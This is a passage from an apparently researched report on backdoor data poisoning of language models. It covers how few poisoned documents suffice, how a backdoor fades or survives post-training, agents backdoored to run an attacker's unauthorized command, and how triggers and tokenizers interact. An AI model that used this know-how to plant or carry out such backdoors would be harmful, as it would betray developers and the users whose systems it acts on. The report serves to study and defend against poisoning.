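Each developer's model still has to learn the backdoor from whatever part of the poisoned set remains after crawling, filtering and rewriting. The figure of 250 documents in the example with developers A, B and C comes from pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Earlier studies set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Few attackers could get that much text into a corpus, so Souly and colleagues tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of the corpus's size.

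### The 72 models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal because an earlier study found that it makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, which gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with 6 to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

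The team designed the backdoor to make a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team had it continue 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a value of 50 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably degraded.

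With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size. The table shows the results for the Chinchilla-optimal corpora. The last two columns are approximate because they come from Anthropic's published charts.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen before perplexity rose | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 190 | 240 |
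| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140–150 | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

With 500 documents, the rises were even closer across the four sizes, at about 355 to 460. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

Of the three amounts tested, 250 documents was the smallest that worked. The threshold for this payload lies between 100 and 250, and the charts suggest that it differs somewhat between models.

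The rise in perplexity is also an average over all the test prompts, so it doesn't show the attack success rate, which is the share of those prompts that produced gibberish. A model that produced extremely random text on some prompts and normal text on the rest could have the same average as one that produced mildly garbled text on all of them.

### Why a fixed count matters for different developers

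If a backdoor required poisoned documents to make up a fixed share of the training data, a poisoned set just large enough for one developer's model would usually fail on another's with a larger corpus. Matching the 0.0035% share for the smallest model in the table would take about 5,400 poisoned documents for the 13-billion-parameter model, about 123,000 for Olmo 3, which was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and about 496,000 for Beam, which was trained on 23.8 trillion.

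If the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack works, an attacker needs about the same number to backdoor each developer's model, whatever the size of its corpus. The outcome then depends mainly on how many of those documents each developer's pipeline lets through. Large corpora may even be at greater risk because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the opportunities to insert malicious text grow with the dataset while the number of documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant.

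However, the experiment is weaker evidence for this than the range from 6 to 260 billion tokens suggests, because the largest models were trained on the largest corpora. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution by clean text. Only the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters were trained on corpora of different sizes, and for each the largest corpus was four times the smallest. In both models, the gibberish appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the corpus. But the gibberish increased gradually enough, especially in the smaller model, that a modest effect of dilution could have gone unnoticed.

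No run used more than about 40 tokens per parameter. Developers often train small models on far more text than that, so the experiment provides the least evidence about small models trained on a very large corpus. Beam's corpus is also about 90 times the size of the experiment's largest. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models.

#### What the experiment did not vary

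One team trained all 72 models and did not compare different developers' curation, data mixtures or tokenizers. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns the backdoor once the poisoned documents are in its training data, and whether model size or corpus size changes that, but not whether two developers' models would both learn it. The team also measured the gibberish before any post-training.

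The experiments put every poisoned document into the training data. A real pipeline would probably filter out many of them, because a page with hundreds of random tokens looks like low-quality text. Graf and colleagues' simulation implies that a planted comment has a 4% chance of being included in a corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant about 6,250 comments to get 250 included.

Even 250 comments might not be enough, because a 37-word comment has about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680. Souly and colleagues did not vary document length, so their results don't show whether 250 short passages would work as well as 250 long ones.

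It is also unknown whether repeating a poisoned document has the same effect as adding a different one. In these experiments, each poisoned document had its own opening and its own random tokens. A developer who repeats high-scoring pages, as Ettinger and colleagues did up to seven times for Olmo 3, might turn 50 poisoned documents into 350 exposures.

### How the poison is spread through training

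Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues used partly trained copies of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to test how the arrangement of the poison affects learning. The backdoor was meant to make the model switch to German. They do not report how many continuations per prompt they used to measure the attack success rate.

A model updates its weights after each batch of text, and Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The team started from the copy saved halfway through pretraining and varied two settings:

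- **Density:** poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any.
- **Frequency:** such a batch came at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

At a given density, the models needed about the same number of poisoned samples whether the poisoned batches came one after another or with clean batches in between. This supports the main result, because runs with less frequent poisoned batches had processed more clean text by the time they reached the same number of poisoned samples.

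The model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed more densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. About 1,000 poisoned samples are spread over ten batches at 10% density but only two at 50%, so the model gets fewer updates from the same samples at the higher density.

If this explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant partly because the documents were spread thinly. When 250 documents are scattered through billions of tokens, nearly every one falls in a different batch and contributes to a separate update. Most developers shuffle their data, so poisoned web documents would usually be spread thinly too. The team also expects that realistic attacks would rarely put many poisoned documents in the same batch.

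#### Early or late poison

In another test, the team took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each on up to ten batches made up entirely of poisoned text. Each copy needed about four batches to learn the backdoor well, even though the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. The team used the same learning rate for all three. With Pythia's original learning rates, which fall during training, the copies needed a similar number of batches, but the results for the earliest copy were noisier.

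The amount of clean text before the poison therefore seems to matter little, at least in this model. Two developers' models could both end up with the backdoor even if they were trained on the same poisoned documents at different points in training. But four batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, far more than 250. The payload and the model also differed from those in the main experiment, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason not to assume that 250 is the number needed in every training run.

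### How the backdoor fades

Training on clean text after the poisoned documents has a clearer effect. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps after the attack success rate had reached almost 100%, and the backdoor slowly weakened.

How fast the backdoor weakened depended on how the team had arranged the poisoned data. They compared three arrangements that had all produced almost perfect backdoors. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The team did not conclude which arrangement makes a backdoor last longest, because three cases are too few. Still, two models with equally strong backdoors can differ later, even if both then train only on clean text.

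In a separate test, the team poisoned the copy from step 142,000 with five batches and then trained it on clean text to the end of Pythia's original schedule. Its attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In a decline of this kind, the rate drops about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000, so the backdoor weakens quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

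The clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. It almost stopped doing this soon after the clean training began, but still responded to the real trigger on some prompts. A tester trying random odd words would therefore have been less likely to find the backdoor after the clean training than before.

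These clean phases were short. At Pythia's batch size, 1,700 steps are about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of its full training. In a run of several trillion tokens, a backdoor learned only from early text would be followed by far more clean training. But if the poison is spread evenly through the corpus, as in the main experiment, the model keeps encountering it until pretraining ends.

### Late phases with selected data

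Many developers now end pretraining with a shorter phase, often called midtraining, that gives more weight to text they consider especially good. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, used two such phases for Olmo 3. Souly and colleagues did not test these phases, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently in them.

The late phase could strengthen or weaken a backdoor. Suppose two developers each have 250 poisoned documents in their main corpus, but the first developer's selection for the late phase includes 30 of them and the second's includes none. The first model trains on poisoned documents again near the end, perhaps several times if the developer repeats the selected text. The second model trains only on clean text in that phase, which would probably weaken its backdoor. The two released models could then differ even though both learned the link from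 the same documents.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so each late document changes the weights less. In the fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, poison placed at the end was ineffective when the learning rate had fallen steadily. A reminder late in training might therefore have less effect than its timing suggests, and the clean text there might also remove less of the backdoor.

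Research on memorization gives some indirect evidence about whether it matters when poisoned documents appear in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained six 1-billion-parameter models on text that included invented biographies, book passages and test questions, inserted at different stages of pretraining. The models could forget text they stopped encountering, so *Hubble* recommends putting sensitive data early in training. If backdoors behave similarly, a developer who uses general web text first and carefully selected text last would have some protection that a developer who mixes everything evenly would not.

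### Where the share still matters

No other team appears to have repeated the 72-model experiment with the same setup. Several later studies are relevant to the claim that the number of poisoned documents matters rather than their share of the training data, and some of their results conflict with it.

Wei and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they also worked with pretraining. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and inserted the same texts into both corpora, some once and others up to 256 times. With the same number of copies, the models memorized a text better in the smaller corpus because the copies made up a larger share of the training data.

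This conflicts with a general rule that only the count matters, but perhaps not with the backdoor result. *Hubble* tested how well a model memorizes particular texts. The poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment all taught one simple link, which the model could learn without memorizing any single document. Clean text never contained the trigger, so training on it would do little to weaken the link.

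Given the memorization result, if one developer's model recites a canary string and another's does not, the second model may have been trained on just as many copies in a larger corpus. Its failure to recite the canary would then be a poor guide to whether it had learned a backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) disputes the importance of the number of poisoned examples, although it tested fine-tuning rather than pretraining. It measured how often Gemma 3 models mentioned a chosen entity after training on poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, so doubling the count at the same share made no difference. This may be because each clean answer that omits the entity weakens the habit of mentioning it, whereas clean text without a trigger does not weaken a backdoor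 in the same way. The poison made up 40% of these datasets, a much larger share than web poison could reach.

The content of the clean data can matter as well as its amount. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. In its experiments, a model picked up a habit of answering in German when the clean examples were sequences of numbers. Adding ordinary instructions and answers weakened the habit, and when these replaced all the clean number sequences, the rate of German answers was 0%. If pretraining works similarly, an attacker could need different numbers of poisoned documents for two developers whose corpora are equally large but contain different mixtures of data. The setting was too artificial to show how large the difference would be.

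For damage to a model's general quality, the share does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Halving the poison rate therefore divides the damage by 2ᵃ. C and a changed with model size and training length. The team used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do and did not test any trigger. Its result is compatible with backdoors needing a fixed number of poisoned documents. A few hundred documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens would barely affect a model's performance on ordinary text, so a developer would be unlikely to notice a backdoor from a drop in general quality.

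### More complex payloads

Gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and later experiments suggest that it does. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that made an agent take a hidden extra action. They found that success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, and that the backdoor never succeeded with fewer than 750.

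This suggests that the number of poisoned samples needed can stay nearly constant as clean data grows and still be higher for a harder payload. But the 750 fine-tuning examples can't be compared directly with the 250 web documents, because they are different units.

Hu and colleagues put 250 poisoned documents in the pretraining data of models of three sizes. The finished agents never ran the attacker's command in any of the 32 answers sampled per prompt. The payload's complexity may not be the only reason, because they ran each test only once and, as in their test with 2,500 documents, measured the result after post-training.

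## Whether backdoors from pretraining survive post-training

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of their 250 poisoned documents before any post-training. Most people use only finished chatbots, and these can share a backdoor only if it survives each developer's post-training.

### The first tests on chatbots

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2024. They built five sizes of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with a poison rate of 0.1%, then used clean data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tested four attacks, each in its own set of models.

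| Payload | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Preferring one product, or believing a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

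Three of the four attacks persisted through post-training. The fourth, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, may have failed because the models were too weak, as the team suspects. Another possible explanation is that the safety training used the same public dataset from which the team had taken the harmful requests in its poison, so it trained the models directly against that attack.

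The poisoned documents imitated chats. Each developer has its own format for marking who is speaking, and the documents used the formats of five other models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Falcon. None of these matched the format that the OLMo models learned in post-training, yet three attacks still worked. This suggests that a backdoor can carry over to a chat format that the poison never contained. But all the OLMo models had the same post-training recipe, so the experiment does not show whether a backdoor would survive other recipes.

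The gibberish attack also persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but a tenth of that had no clear effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, about 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough before post-training and about 168,000 were not. Post-training may therefore not greatly increase the amount of poison a gibberish attack needs, although the two teams used different documents and tests.

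Although the attack on safety training failed, *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, found that backdoors could stay active through safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team added its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data. The study therefore does not show that scattered web documents can plant an equally durable backdoor.

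### A backdoor followed through every stage

The most complete evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who published their results in October 2026. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. The main runs had a poison rate of 0.1%, which works out to roughly half a million short documents. The team then turned each model into a command-line agent in three clean stages:

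- supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands;
- preference training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers;
- reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The team tested its payload, an unauthorized command, with two kinds of trigger. One was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent reads. The other was a kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request.

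The table shows the average of three training runs for each model and trigger. All columns except the last give the share of about 1,000 test prompts for which at least one of 32 answers contained the command. The last column gives the share of individual answers that contained it.

| Trigger | Parameters | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Individual answers at the end |
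|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

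The success rates rose during clean fine-tuning, when the models learned the agent format. The largest base model's 30.2% success rate comes mostly from one run, which already reached 85% before fine-tuning.

The two later stages changed little. One likely reason is that both adjust a model's behaviour on the prompts they use, and none of those prompts contained the trigger. The models therefore almost never produced the command during these stages, so there was almost nothing to correct.

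In the last column, the model with the strongest backdoor produced the command in 50.9% of answers, far more than the 8% expected if every prompt were equally likely to trigger it. It must therefore have produced the command almost every time on some prompts and rarely on others. A user whose request happened to contain the ordinary string would have had about a 50% chance of getting the unauthorized command on the first try.

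The poison did not noticeably affect the models' other abilities. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

#### Variation between identical recipes

Success rates differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. With the ordinary string, the three finished 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, although only the random seed differed in their training. The 4-billion-parameter agents varied less with this string, from 87.9% to 96.7%, but with the rare string they ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

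Two developers could therefore get very different success rates from the same poison even if their pipelines were identical. Comparing two post-training recipes would also take several runs of each, since a single pair of runs could differ by a factor of three by chance.

#### Stating a rule or showing examples

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind demonstrated the backdoor in imitation conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The other stated in ordinary prose that the trigger should be answered with the command. The table above shows results for the second kind.

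| Trigger, 4-billion-parameter model | Documents that state the rule | Documents that demonstrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

These figures are again for finished agents with 32 answers per prompt. The team suggests that demonstrations teach a habit of responding, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite. On this account, a stated rule teaches the model something closer to a fact, which post-training never contradicts and which the model can apply in a format it has not seen with the trigger. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

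Other results fit the idea that the models learned something general. The 4-billion-parameter model responded about as often to file paths absent from the poison as to those in it (92.0% and 92.2% after fine-tuning). Moving the rare string to a random place in the request changed the final success rate only from 10.5% to 12.5%.

Demonstrations can plant a backdoor that survives post-training, since they worked well for Zhang and colleagues' gibberish payload. A model can produce gibberish in many ways, whereas the command has to contain one exact address, so the difference between the two designs may be smaller for simpler payloads.

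#### Smaller amounts of poison

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the 250 used in the earlier gibberish experiment. At the 4% inclusion probability from the simulation of public comments, an attacker would have to plant about 12.5 million texts to get that many into one corpus. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, but could run each only once. The table shows the results for the rare string when the documents state the rule, with 32 answers per prompt.

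| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | Success after all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The team bases its claim that the backdoor can survive at a poison rate of 0.0005% on the 1.4% figure. The command appeared in only about 0.07% of all answers, but the effect is probably real because the rate was 0% on the same tasks without the trigger. Even a tester who knew the trigger and drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would see the command less than once on average. No run with the ordinary string and 2,500 documents produced the command after all three stages, but the team tried this only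 in the two smaller models.

The results don't follow a clear pattern. The largest model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues put down to chance. The middle model's 20.8% is also much higher than the 4.0% average for models of the same size in the main experiment, even though it was trained on fewer poisoned documents and they made up a smaller share of the corpus. Either chance or the shorter training, with less clean text, could explain this. These runs show that small amounts of poison can sometimes have an effect that survives post-training, but they cannot establish a threshold for this payload.

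### Planted preferences after fine-tuning

In their experiment on preferences between rival companies, Graf and colleagues also measured how much of the effect survived fine-tuning. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. For each of three pairs of rivals, they wrote 40 examples for training and 20 for testing. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples.

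The table shows how much more often the poisoned models favoured the planted company than clean models of the same size did, at a poison rate of 0.1%.

| Parameters | Base model | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
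| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

All five base models learned the preference about equally well, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The decline was broadly the same when the team wrote the poison in two formats that were less like chat.

The trend is less clear at lower poison rates. At 0.001%, the remaining effects were 1.8, 3.1, 4.2, 1.5 and 2.3 points from the smallest model to the largest. The share that survived still fell, from 60% in the smallest model to 21% in the largest, but mainly because the larger base models had picked up more of the preference. The remaining effects are also small relative to the number of test pairs, so the difference between the two largest models may be chance.

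### Whether larger models keep more of a backdoor

Hu and colleagues found higher success rates in larger models, while Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of what they had learned. The two experiments differ in so many ways that these results need not conflict. The most capable chatbots would be the most exposed to a shared backdoor if post-training removes less from larger models, and the least exposed if it removes more.

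| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.6–4 billion | 65 million–1.3 billion |
| Trigger | A string in the prompt | None |
| Payload | One exact command | A preference for a company |
| Measure | At least one success in 32 answers | Which of two statements the model rates as more probable |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |
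| Trend with size | Final success rate rose | Share of the original effect that survived fell |

The last row compares different quantities. Graf and colleagues could measure the preference before and after fine-tuning and calculate how much was left. Hu and colleagues mostly could not, because their base models had not yet learned to act as agents. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare link through post-training. But larger models may instead have learned the link better during pretraining, then lost the same share of it as smaller ones.

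The preference experiment had no trigger, which could matter too. Ordinary chat examples can change how a model compares two companies even if they mention neither, and a larger model may generalize more readily from such examples. The same examples are less likely to change how a model responds to a trigger string that never appears in them. A larger model could therefore lose more of a planted opinion and still keep more of a backdoor.

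Other studies do not settle the question. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat private prompts when shown the trigger, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. They also note that earlier studies disagreed, and that some, including *Sleeper Agents*, suggested larger models are more vulnerable. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoned fine-tuning data on 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. That result concerns how easily models learn the poisoned behavior, not how well they retain it through later training.

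Hu and colleagues expect production models, which are far larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable. Their main experiment gives this some support. It held the corpus and the number of poisoned documents fixed, and the average success rate rose with each increase in model size for both triggers. But the experiment covers only three sizes, and the single runs with 50,000 documents did not show the same rise, so it would be premature to extrapolate the trend to models hundreds of times larger.

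### Why some post-training removes a backdoor

Two experiments used the same public collection of human preferences about safe answers but had opposite results. In the study by Hu and colleagues, preference training on this data barely affected the unauthorized command. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on the same collection switched off a backdoor in models of three sizes.

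The second backdoor came from poisoned examples of how to refuse harmful requests. The preference data dealt with the same behaviour, but had little to do with terminal commands. This difference suggests that post-training removes a backdoor more reliably when it trains the model on the behaviour that the payload would change. That could also explain why Zhang and colleagues' attack on safety training failed, and why the German backdoor nearly disappeared after Souly and colleagues trained a model to answer German questions in English. However, the experiments also differ in when the teams planted the backdoor and how they measured it.

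The gibberish backdoor is a partial exception, since it survived even though all ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to give coherent answers. The clean examples never contained the trigger, so the models may have learned to be coherent in general while keeping a separate response to it.

#### Later training on related tasks

Clean training on similar tasks can greatly weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) added a backdoor to finished coding models and then trained them as a developer might, first with supervised fine-tuning on solved programming tasks and then with reinforcement learning. The payload was again an unauthorized command. The table shows its success rate on 100 triggered prompts, each answered once.

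| Parameters | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. This increase was only six prompts, and Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether it would recur. More fine-tuning on the same examples further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

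In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), after clean fine-tuning, a conventional backdoor stopped working entirely in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and almost entirely in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and backdoors from pretraining may be lost at different rates. In pretraining, poisoned web documents are spread across a long run and many contexts, which might embed the link between trigger and behavior more deeply, but there is also far more clean text between them, which might weaken the link. No experiment has planted the same backdoor both ways and then applied the same post-training.

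#### Planted attitudes

Pretraining can also create differences in models' general attitudes that remain after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For two of them, about 1% of the text was extra documents about AI systems, which behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. When asked to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in invented scenarios, the base model with extra good examples chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 51% for the one with extra bad examples and 45% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

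All four models then received the same fine-tuning and preference training, on over two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the unsafe action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct a bad tendency more easily when it is more pronounced.

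These attitudes need no trigger, so they are not backdoors, and the extra text made up a much larger share of the corpus than web poison could. Still, the post-training was much larger than in the backdoor experiments, and one planted attitude survived it while another did not. Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of pretraining produced most of their benefit, so late phases may matter for backdoors too.

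### What different recipes could do to a match

Even if two developers' base models have learned the same backdoor equally well, post-training could make the released models behave differently.

One developer might never teach its model the skill that the payload requires. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the models commonly produced the command only after they had learned to act as agents. If one company turned a base model into a chatbot without access to a terminal, the backdoor might never show in the released model, even if another company's coding agent, built from the same base model, ran the command. The backdoor could still emerge if the first company later trained its chatbot to use a terminal.

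Developers also choose different data for safety and skills. If one company's examples deal with the payload's behaviour and another's do not, the first company could remove the backdoor without knowing about it. The amount of training could matter too. Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment used about 32,000 scored attempts (200 tasks × 10 passes × 16 attempts). Reflection reports over 100 million attempts for Beam, about 3,000 times as many. The small changes in the experiment are therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would survive post-training on that scale, although more training may do little to remove the backdoor if none of it involves the trigger or the payload.

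Later training can also connect the trigger to a different payload. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to add a backdoor, then fine-tuned it again to add a second, known backdoor. In 115 experiments with different setups, the second round erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time, according to the paper. The first backdoor survived intact in 15 cases, and in 19 others its trigger set off the second backdoor's payload.

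Some of these experiments applied several different second rounds to the same backdoored model, with different outcomes. They come closest to testing how different recipes affect one backdoor. But an ordinary developer would not add a backdoor of its own, so the percentages don't show how often normal post-training would erase an existing one.

No published study appears to have applied several developers' post-training recipes to the same base model with a backdoor from pretraining. Such a study would need much less computation than the experiments that produced the poisoned models. Hu and colleagues report that pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 processors, while the three later stages together took about 17 hours on eight or fewer. Other teams may not need to pretrain a model themselves, because Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 versions of their models,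 including the poisoned base models.

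## Trigger types and tokenizers

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the same payload survived post-training far more often when its trigger was an ordinary string than when it was a rare one. The trigger also affects whether two developers' models learn the same backdoor, because one developer's pipeline may alter a trigger that another's leaves intact, and each model receives the trigger in the form its own tokenizer produces.

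### Kinds of trigger

Most of the triggers that researchers have tested fall into three groups:

- **Lexical triggers** are exact strings, such as the invented word in the bicycle post or a fixed phrase.
- **Syntactic and stylistic triggers** depend on how a text is written. An uncommon sentence structure or a biblical tone can set off the backdoor whatever the words are.
- **Semantic triggers** depend on what a text means. A backdoor might respond to any question about bicycle repair, however the user words it.

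Terminology for trigger types varies between papers. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, calls characters and sentences explicit triggers, and style and syntax implicit ones. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "syntactic" for triggers made of particular tokens, which are lexical triggers in this report's terms.

Some triggers fall between these groups. The ordinary string in Hu and colleagues' experiments was a company's name inside a file path. The model also responded to new paths, so it had learned something more general than a list of strings, though perhaps only to react to that name in a path. The team leaves open whether a trigger that goes beyond matching strings would last as well.

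Keyword combinations also fall between exact-string triggers and topic triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of one to five ordinary terms from a specialist field, which can appear anywhere in a request. Each term is an exact string, but together they roughly identify a topic. Adding terms makes accidental activation less likely.

### How tokenizers split an invented word

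Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its developer builds the vocabulary from a sample of text:

1. Start with single characters, or the bytes that encode them, as the only tokens.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the sample.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and merge that pair wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat the count and the merge until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

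The tokenizer keeps its merges in the order it learned them. To split a new word, it starts from the characters and applies the merges in that order.

Suppose the invented word in the bicycle post is "fomberil". Tokenizer A learned its merges from text full of words like "for" and "number", and tokenizer B learned from a different sample. The table shows the merges each tokenizer applies to the word.

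| Step | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | f·o·m·b·e·r·i·l | f·o·m·b·e·r·i·l |
| 1 | f·o·m·b·er·i·l | f·om·b·e·r·i·l |
| 2 | fo·m·b·er·i·l | f·om·b·e·ri·l |
| 3 | fo·m·ber·i·l | f·om·b·e·ril |
| 4 | fo·mber·i·l | No further merge |
| 5 | fo·mber·il | No further merge |

A's model receives three tokens and B's receives five, and the two sequences have no token in common.

These merges are made up, but real tokenizers differ in similar ways. Numbers are an easy example because they are split by fixed rules. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, while Qwen3's makes every digit a separate token. An invented part number, 7294518, becomes 729·451·8 for Llama 3 and 7·2·9·4·5·1·8 for Qwen3.

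### Why different splits need not prevent a match

Two models can learn the same backdoor even if their tokenizers split the trigger word differently. A's tokenizer splits it into three tokens, fo·mber·il, and B's splits it into five. Each model receives the same tokens when a user types the word as it received before German text during training. Each can therefore learn to link its own tokens to German text, and the user notices no difference.

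A model can learn a trigger that spans many tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, an open French and English model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. The trigger is a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French.

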